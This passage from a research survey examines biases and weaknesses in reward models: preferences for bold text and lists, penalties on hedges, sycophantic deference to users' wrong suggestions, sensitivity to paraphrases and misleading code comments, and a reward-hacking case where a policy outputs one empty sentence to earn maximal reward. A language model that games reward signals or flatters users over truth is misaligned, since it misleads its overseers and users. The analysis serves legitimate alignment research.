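| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs, and that was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points.

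The set-up made the feature unusually easy to learn. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could lower its loss on them only by rewarding the formatting. The filtering had also removed any pairs that might have taught it the opposite. In an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both good and bad answers, 100 such pairs would probably have less influence. Still, the experiment shows that a weak but consistent signal can produce a strong preference when nothing else in the data contradicts it.

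### How selection and training exploit it

Zhang and colleagues then ran best-of-n sampling using a reward model with both injected preferences. As n increased, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers the language model already writes, which limits how far these shares can rise.

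Training has no such limit. The researchers took a language model that rarely wrote bold text and trained it with the same reward model, comparing three methods. The first two are versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers in advance and the reward model ranks them once. In iterative DPO, the latest version of the model writes new answers in each of three rounds. The third method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training.

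| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of reward-model queries, but the iterative version produced more than six times as many answers with bold text. Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO trains the policy on new answers that it generates in each round. Once the policy starts to use bold text, its next batch contains more answers with bold text, which the reward model scores higher, and training on those scores increases the use of bold text further.

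The policies also improved greatly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. The scores reported here are corrected for length but not for formatting, and GPT-4 favours bold text and lists, so some of the gain may come from the formatting. On GSM8K, where each problem has a definite answer, scores changed little, and PPO's score fell.

Bold text and lists became more common even without the injected pairs, when the researchers ran offline DPO on another model with the reward model trained only on filtered data. An earlier project, RLHFlow, had trained a policy from the same starting model as in the table, using iterative DPO and a reward model without any injected preference. Bold text appeared in 41.5% of that policy's answers.

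## Confident, hedged and flattering phrasing

Unlike bold text, a phrase such as "I think" changes what an answer claims. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" name the same city, but the second also signals that the reader should check. A reward model can treat padding in much the same way in every answer, but how it should treat a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct, because the warning is useful when the answer is wrong and a nuisance otherwise. Similarly, agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is mistaken.

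### The ideal order

Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst:

1. correct
2. correct, with a hedge
3. wrong, with a hedge
4. wrong

A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. They apply this standard only to reward models with some ability on the task, since a model must be able to recognise correct answers to follow it.

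Scoring hedged answers below confident ones when they are correct, and above them when they are wrong, creates a sound incentive over many answers, though it may seem unfair when a hedged guess turns out to be right. Suppose hedging lowers the score of a correct answer by c points and raises the score of a wrong answer by g points. A language model that is right with probability p gains on average by hedging when (1 − p)g > pc, which means when p < g/(g + c). If c and g are equal, it gains by hedging whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the reward model also penalises hedges on wrong answers, g is negative, and hedging lowers the average score whatever the value of p.

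### A hedge in front of the answer

To test this, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They used the five reward models from the padding test and four sets of questions: GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of the maths problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mix of reasoning tasks). The percentages below are simple averages over the four sets.

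| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five models usually scored wrong answers higher without a hedge, when ideally the hedged version would score higher. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged version scored higher 62.6% of the time.

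Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it was close to chance even without the hedge, so it had little room to fall.

These models' preference for confident answers is partly defensible, because a hedge in ordinary text is evidence of a mistake. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers from language models were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If exactly one of two answers is right, exactly one is hedged, and the two error rates apply independently, the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time. There is therefore some reason for a reward model to favour the confident answer when it has no other evidence about which is right. But this doesn't justify favouring the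 direct version of a wrong answer over a hedged version, because both make the same claim. The evidence is also weak, since three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalized hedges less on questions they had gotten wrong. They split the questions by whether the model had ranked the plain answers correctly, then compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. A model that had ranked the correct answer too low should prefer its direct version less often. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference barely changed, with the direct version preferred 99.7% of the time when the model had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% when it had not. AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%.

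The test uses only one hedging phrase, which makes up most of the hedged answer. "The answer is 42" has four words, and the hedged version has eleven. The four newer models also gave lower scores to padded maths solutions, so some of the drop in score may be due to length. A neutral opening with the same number of words would help to separate the effect of hedging from the effect of length.

### Confidence labels

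Researchers can also vary confidence by adding a score to an answer without changing its wording. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took preference pairs from RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the answers.

The most informative comparison used two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence number and the other with a low number. A reward model should favour the high number if the answer is a chosen one and the low number if it is a rejected one. ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO whose output probabilities can serve as a reward, consistently favoured the high number in both cases. When Leng and colleagues gave the rejected answer the high number and the chosen answer the low one, both models picked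 the rejected answer much more often than they had without numbers.

However, a rejected answer can still be accurate. RewardBench includes chat and safety pairs, and a high confidence score on an accurate but less helpful answer is not a mistake. The result shows that the models rewarded high confidence scores indiscriminately, but it doesn't measure how often they rewarded false confidence.

Leng and colleagues also found that two language models reported mostly high confidence after preference training but used more of the scale before it. This is consistent with the policy learning the reward model's bias. However, one of the two was trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the preference data alone may be enough to produce the effect.

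Fein and colleagues repeated the test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models gave higher scores to particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the model scored the correct answer highest, and which label gave that answer its highest score. A well-calibrated model should score higher labels above lower ones on the questions it gets right, so correctness and the top-scoring label should have a strong positive correlation.

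| Reward model | Correlation between preferred label and correctness |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest. A correlation near zero can result from overconfidence, with the model favouring "high" nearly every time, or from the model choosing labels haphazardly.

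Skywork-Llama-8B made the best use of labels but almost never preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct one, so handling labels well evidently doesn't carry over to handling sentences. Phrases that express certainty may not help an answer either. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that generative judges, including GPT-4o, scored answers lower when they expressed certainty or doubt than when they were stated plainly, and that expressions of doubt lowered scores the most.

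### Three things called sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least three kinds of behaviour, which need different tests.

| Behaviour | Example | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | The answer opens with "What a thoughtful question!" | The answer |
| Agreement with an opinion | The user calls modern art lazy, and the answer agrees | The answer |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | The user writes "I think it's Sydney", and the answer says Sydney | The prompt |

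Praise, much like padding, adds little to an answer. Opinions are harder to judge because there may be no correct view, so human votes like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected are a better standard.

Questions with a correct answer allow a stricter test. The tester adds a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and checks whether the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. The answers all respond to the same altered prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

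### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is ..." to each question, followed by either a wrong answer or the right one. They kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. On these questions, the model should never score a suggested answer highest when it is wrong, and should always do so when it is right.

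| Reward model | Sides with wrong suggestion | Sides with right suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B's 99.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always agreed with the user would score 100% in both columns. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the best at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but it still agreed with almost a quarter of the wrong ones. DeBERTa initially ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions, but on only 60.2% after the user endorsed that answer in one sentence, so many of its original rankings must have been fragile.

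The target of 0% for wrong suggestions is too strict when the model has low confidence in its answer. Suppose a judge gives the correct option a 40% chance and each of the three others 20%. It also treats users as right 60% of the time and as picking a wrong option at random otherwise. If the user suggests one of the wrong options, the judge should raise that option's chance to 53% and lower the correct option's to 24%. Siding with the user is then reasonable, although mistaken. If the judge had initially given the correct option a 90% chance, it should keep its answer.

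Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the model ranked correctly, which removed many of the uncertain cases but not the lucky guesses. A model that picks at random from four options gets a quarter of the questions right, and all of those stay in the test.

The rates also varied by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the user's wrong suggestion on 75.6% of the maths questions but 26.5% of those in PlausibleQA, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so on 51.0% and 11.7%. The maths answers contained no working, so the reward models had little information beyond the user's suggestion and whatever they could calculate.

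The same deference can help when the user is right. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B got wrong on its own, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. This makes the bias hard to remove, since a correction that makes the model ignore users would discard useful information.

The behaviour may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models also deferred to wrong answers attributed to sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the outside source more often. If reward models behave similarly, the user-suggestion test partly measures how much weight they give to any claim in the prompt. Attributing the same suggestion to a textbook would help show whether it matters that the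 suggestion comes from the user.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models learn this preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

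The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was tested on 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception and asked for comments. It preferred an answer that agreed with the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

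The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement. The brief corrections were written by hand and gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model, which gave the agreeing answers an advantage in detail and polish. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, but its agreeing answers were still selected in this way.

Crowd workers without internet access had similar trouble, becoming less reliable at choosing the explained correction as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more votes from non-experts might therefore not solve the problem. Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured, while two forms increased during reinforcement learning.

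Recent papers give preference data a smaller role in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several open language models. It concluded that most sycophancy arises in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and that later preference training has a secondary effect.

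A reward model can still increase sycophancy that it did not originally cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. This condition depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy's agreeing answers are usually its worst ones, training may reduce sycophancy even if the reward model gives a small bonus for agreement.

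### Opposite edits to both answers

Most of the tests above use short or specially written answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench from the human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. It covers 12 biases, including three that concern tone:

- **Assertiveness**: the answer sounds certain ("Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9").
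- **Authority**: the answer cites a source, which may be invented.
- **Sycophancy**: the answer flatters the user or agrees with them.

The researchers sampled 500 pairs for each bias. Except in the length test, they used only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the chosen one, to reduce the influence of a preference for long answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed the feature from the chosen answer and added it to the rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each new pair, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which it no longer agreed with the human label. This left 351 pairs for assertiveness, 380 for authority and 295 for sycophancy.

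Editing both answers in opposite directions makes the test harder than editing only one. If a reward model adds 0.4 points for an assertive tone, removing that tone from the chosen answer and adding it to the rejected one shrinks the chosen answer's lead by 0.8 points.

Two annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs across seven biases. The intended feature was present in 95% of them, and the better answer was still better in 97%. Sycophancy was the hardest to add, and the rewriter succeeded in 13 of 16 pairs. It changed only the answers, so if a prompt contained no opinion to agree with, the rewriter could add little besides praise.

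The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct rankings that become wrong after the edits. The table covers a selection of models.

| Model | Type | Assertiveness | Authority | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Scoring | 6.3% | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Scoring | 7.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Scoring | 20.7% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
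| GRM-Llama3-8B | Scoring | 28.1% | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 11.6% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 17.7% | 12.9% | 26.9% |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | Generative, trained as a judge | 43.8% | 21.6% | 30.0% |

Scoring and generative models overlap in robustness, so the choice of model matters more than the choice between the two designs. Specialised training as a judge does not guarantee robustness, as Selene's results show. Accuracy on unaltered pairs is also a poor guide. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B ranked 83.1% and 83.0% of these pairs correctly, but their sensitivity rates across all the biases that apply to scoring models were 23.3% and 11.4%.

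The sensitivity rate counts flips in only one direction, which can make a model look more biased than it is. Over the same biases, the edits turned 288 of Skywork-Llama-8B's correct rankings wrong and 243 of its wrong rankings right. The net loss was 45 of 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056). For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the counts were 588 and 161, a net loss of 14.2 points. Its errors were clearly systematic, while most of Skywork-Llama-8B's flips look more like general instability. The filtering probably helped both models, because it kept only edited pairs in which another strong judge still preferred the chosen answer.

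Like Arena-StyleConflict, the rate also misses overcorrection, since a reward model that penalised every confident answer would look robust.

Skywork-Llama-8B did far better on JudgeBiasBench than when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the better answer. One likely reason is that a few confident words matter less in a long answer than a hedge does in a one-line answer. Another possible reason is that JudgeBiasBench mainly adds certainty to the worse answer, and reward models may penalise doubt more than they reward certainty.

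### Confident errors and invented citations

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer generative judges on questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain or to cite invented research, and the correct answers to sound hesitant or informal. Each test had 500 answer pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy against confident wrong answers | Accuracy against wrong answers with invented citations |
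|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Confident wording rarely misled these judges, but Gemma 4 did no better than chance on pairs with invented citations. Yin and colleagues give no accuracy for the unaltered pairs, so we can't tell how much either edit lowered accuracy. Still, both tests draw on the same collection of questions, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain the gap of 20 to 42 points between them.

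The rewriting may have made the confidence test too easy, since the paper's example of a hedged correct answer, about whether hair and nails grow after death, contains no hedge. In the citation test, one correct answer ends with "not totally sure though", so hesitant wording may account for some of the errors in that test. That example is also debatable because the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism "confirmed", and the answer labelled wrong says that the paper documented a link with vaccination. No such link exists, but Wakefield's paper did claim one before it was retracted.

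Citations had the weakest effect of the three tone biases on the scoring models in the JudgeBiasBench table, which makes the newer judges' results surprising. The questions may explain the difference, because a citation matters most when an answer depends on a single fact, as in TruthfulQA, and less in a long answer with many other strengths and weaknesses. A real citation is good evidence, unlike the word "undoubtedly". But a reward model that can't look up the source can't reliably tell from the wording whether it exists, and penalising every citation would also lower the scores of answers that cite real research.

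## Rewordings that keep the meaning

Unlike adding a hedge or a citation, adding a space before a comma doesn't change what an answer claims. A careful paraphrase shouldn't either, so neither edit should change which of two answers a reward model ranks higher.

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench to test this. They took preference pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test set that covers chat, safety, maths and code, and applied 28 kinds of edit to them. After each edit, a robust reward model should satisfy

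1[RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l)] = 1[RM(x̃, ỹ_w) > RM(x̃, ỹ_l)]

where x is the prompt, y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and the tildes mark the edited versions. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the answer that wins before the edit should also win after it.

The condition compares rankings rather than scores because an edit can justifiably lower both scores without changing which answer is better. But it doesn't require the ranking to be correct, so a reward model that always prefers the worse answer would still meet it. The results therefore only make sense alongside the model's accuracy on the original pairs.

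### Three families of edits

One prompt in the benchmark asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The worse answer names three.

| Version | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dolphin and shark. | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. |
| Spaces around punctuation | Dolphin and shark . | Common ocean animals include sharks , whales , and dolphins . |
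| Paraphrase | Shark and dolphin. | The ocean is home to a variety of creatures [then the same three animals]. |
| Typos | Dolphin anw shark. | Common pcean animals include syarks, whales, and dolphins. |

The controlled edits follow fixed templates, so they can't change the meaning. One adds spaces, and another puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers. A more unusual edit encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and adds an explanation of the cipher for the reward model.

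The naturalistic edits imitate noise that a reward model might receive in practice. Some are paraphrases by Llama-3-70B. Others are back-translations, in which a program translates the text into Spanish and back five times. The typo edits change one character in 30% of the words. All of these edits can alter the meaning slightly. For back-translation, an automatic check rejects versions that differ too much from the original.

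The third family of edits is specific to code, maths and safety. For code, one edit renames variables and removes unnecessary spaces, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. For maths, another swaps the formats in which the two solutions present their final answers. The safety edits surround a request with the kind of text people use to get chatbots to break their rules, to test whether the reward model still ranks a refusal above a harmful answer.

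### How ten leading models did

Wu and colleagues tested ten public models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven output scores and three are generative. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of them lost. (The "v0.2" models are older than the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.)

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B v0.2 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) |
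|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Back-translation | 15 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Typos (neighbouring keys) | 4 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 32 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| Renamed code variables | 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
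| Swapped maths formats | 23 | 8 | −1 | 19 | 15 |

Across all ten models and 28 edits, changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 22 points to a loss of 86. Quotation marks and spaces had almost no effect, so not every unusual input is a problem. Generative models also lost accuracy, and the largest model that outputs a score did worse than several smaller ones on typos and renamed variables. On the safety pairs, some models kept or improved their accuracy, while others fell far below chance.

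The model that gained 22 points was QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which had an accuracy of only 71% on the full set of original pairs. Its accuracy on code rose from 70% to 91% when the comment "# bad" followed every line of both programs. Although this is an improvement, such a large change is a sign of instability, since the comment gives no information about which program is better.

The worst results came from code. When "# bad" and "# good" comments contradicted the programs' actual correctness, eight of the ten models fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96% to 10%, which means it consistently preferred the wrong program. With "# bad" on both programs, nine of the ten models lost at most 7 points, so the larger drops came from the contrast between the labels.

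A person might also distrust a program whose author calls every line bad. Another edit avoids this objection by pasting the wrong program after the correct one, and the correct program after the wrong one. The pasted code never runs, so the correct program still works and the wrong one still fails. Eight of the ten models fell to 50% or lower. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 86% to 13%, almost an exact reversal, as if it had judged each answer mainly by the program at its end.

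The edits also changed which reward model was most accurate. Among the seven score-output models, the leader on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. In maths, for example, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B led with 98% on the original pairs, but after the format swap InternLM2-20B led with 95% to URM's 91%. Some of these changes mean little because the leading models started so close together, with four of the seven at 91% or 92% on the full set of pairs.

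### The boxed answer

The format swap exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In every maths pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" header. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they had the box would rank every pair correctly before the swap and wrongly after it.

None of the ten models behaved like that, but several relied partly on the format. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from just above 95% to 73%. The calculation used earlier for markdown gives a rough estimate of how much the format contributed. If the box helps the correct answer before the swap and hurts it equally afterwards, these accuracies imply a format bonus of about 0.5 noise units and a margin of 1.1 for everything else. With the same format on both answers, the model would have ranked about 87% of pairs correctly.

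After the swap, raw scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones, which Wu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the formats. A reward model could overfit this way without being trained on the test set. Boxed answers are common in maths datasets, so it could learn to associate them with good solutions. Developers who choose between versions by RewardBench score would then tend to keep those that favour boxed answers. InternLM2-20B's performance barely changed, so a model can do well on these pairs without relying on the format.

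The remaining margin of 1.1 also partly reflects how the solutions are written. *AceMath* (2024) points out that people wrote the correct solutions in these pairs and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which gives a reward model another way to tell them apart. The RewardMATH benchmark removes much of this difference by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution and comparing it with nine wrong solutions from language models. On this benchmark, most reward models picked the correct solution about 30% of the time or less.

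That figure isn't directly comparable with 95%, because guessing among ten solutions succeeds only 10% of the time. But a model with an independent 95% chance of winning each comparison would beat all nine wrong solutions 63% of the time. The actual result was lower, which suggests that the original pairs were unusually easy.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer a fair test of leading models, partly because of the boxed answers and partly because scores are so high that they leave little room for improvement. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses prompts that earlier benchmarks had not. Its questions are also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much models had overfitted to RewardBench. The format swap is better evidence of overfitting because the problems and solutions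 stay the same.

### Is the edited text too strange?

Few users write prompts in a cipher, and lookalike letters mostly appear in scanned documents or deliberate tricks. Developers could reasonably ignore the results if only such inputs caused problems.

Paraphrases also lowered accuracy, even though they read like ordinary text. Accuracy for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 91% to 75%, a loss of about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Typos usually lowered accuracy less, with a median loss of about 5 points across the ten models when the errors came from neighbouring keys. The weakness to paraphrases matters more for training, because policies write fluent text and rarely make typos.

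The weakness of the paraphrase test is that rewording may change which answer is better. A strong language model can tidy up the worse answer or drop a useful detail from the better one, and either would narrow the difference in quality between them. Wu and colleagues did only small manual checks, so some of the 8 to 16 points in the table may come from changes in quality.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an edit preserves meaning only if people would prefer the same answer before and after it. The paper searches for rewordings that reverse a particular model's ranking and finds them for two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. This shows that newer models still have the weakness, but because the search continues until a ranking is reversed, it can't show how often an ordinary rewording would reverse one.

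*Reward Auditor* applied the same edits to 26 reward models, including two from the V2 series, using chat pairs from RM-Bench. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in the better answer for 20 of the models. Translating the answers did so for 22, and typos in the prompt for only 11.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not get better at handling synonyms over three generations. The standardised loss of confidence was 0.38 for the first version, 0.44 for v0.2 and 0.45 for V2, even though V2 is far better at ignoring length and markdown. The synonym test may be unusually hard on RM-Bench chat pairs, however, because the two answers differ mainly in an inserted factual error, which swapping key words for synonyms could obscure. In maths and code, the 26 models were much more stable.

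### Why exact words can matter

How a model calculates its reward may affect how much it depends on particular words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs trained on the same data from the same starting models. An explicit reward model is the usual design, which computes a score from the language model's internal state. An implicit one has no added scoring layer, and uses the language model's own probabilities:

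r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more likely.

This ties the reward to exact words. If training makes "Yes" a more likely first word, other first words such as "Certainly" must become less likely overall, even though they mean the same thing. Making "No" less likely can also make "Never" more likely. An explicit model can avoid this if its internal states for "Yes" and "Certainly" are similar, because whatever raises the score of one then raises the score of the other.

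Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

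The effects are smaller on ordinary chat data. The table shows average accuracy for reward models built on six language models. The reworded column combines paraphrases with translations into French and Spanish.

| Design | Original answers | Reworded answers | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 75.2% | 66.5% | 8.7 |
| Implicit | 64.6% | 60.2% | 4.4 |

The implicit models were less accurate in both cases, but they lost fewer points. They also lost a slightly smaller share of their advantage over guessing (30%, compared with 35% for the explicit models). The chat results therefore confirm that explicit models are more accurate overall, but not that rewording harms implicit models more. Explicit models also lost accuracy, so an explicit design doesn't remove the problem.

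### Models that grade reasoning steps

Some reward models already give stable scores when an answer is reworded, so they can show what stability leaves out. *Reward Under Attack* tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Skywork's model estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, so the score of the last step is used for the whole solution. Qwen's model detects errors, so the lowest step score is used instead. GPT-4o made the edits, and the table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

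| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Unclear | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models pass the rewording test easily. But when the question was replaced with an unrelated one, which made the solution worthless, the score fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 on average. The paper's text is inconsistent with its summary table about which model handled this better. According to the text, Skywork's scores mostly fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changed. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) had earlier used the same two changes to test how far reward models rely on the question.

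The hallucination test described earlier, which lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15, is harder to judge. In the paper's example, the edit adds an unfounded assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. If the rest of the solution ignores the assumption, the final answer can still be right, so a high score is partly justified for a model that predicts success. It isn't justified for Qwen's model, which is meant to find faulty steps. Many corrupted solutions lost a full point under Qwen's model, but many others lost almost nothing.

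The researchers then used process reward models to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition for high-school students. With Qwen's reward model, the average reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error for the reward model to penalize.

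With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The reward could therefore rise almost to its maximum without the policy learning to solve the problems. The low accuracy doesn't show that training damaged the policy, which was already too weak to solve many of them.

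Rewording also had a much larger effect after training. On new problems from AIME 2025, the average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. The paper attributes this 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395 points) to style. The other 57% is not necessarily due to better reasoning, because a paraphrase may keep some of the features that the policy exploited, such as the layout of the argument.

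The drop of 0.169 is about eight times the 0.02 drop that rewording caused in the scores of ordinary solutions, which fits the earlier point that training can find weaknesses that hand-made edits miss. But model size may explain part of the difference, because the test on ordinary solutions used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and the training used the smaller one. The smaller model was much easier to exploit in another experiment, where the researchers searched for 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, the tokens they found raised the small model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. Tokens found in the same way for the larger model raised its average only from 0.320 to 0.377.

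## Training reward models on perturbed answers

Perturbations that reveal a weakness in a reward model can also be used to train it. In this method, called augmentation, developers alter answers from a preference dataset and add the altered copies to the training set. Each copy needs a label, which largely determines what the model learns. If a bulleted copy is labeled as good as the original, the model learns to ignore bullets, but if the copy is labeled worse than some other answer, the model may learn to give bulleted answers lower scores.

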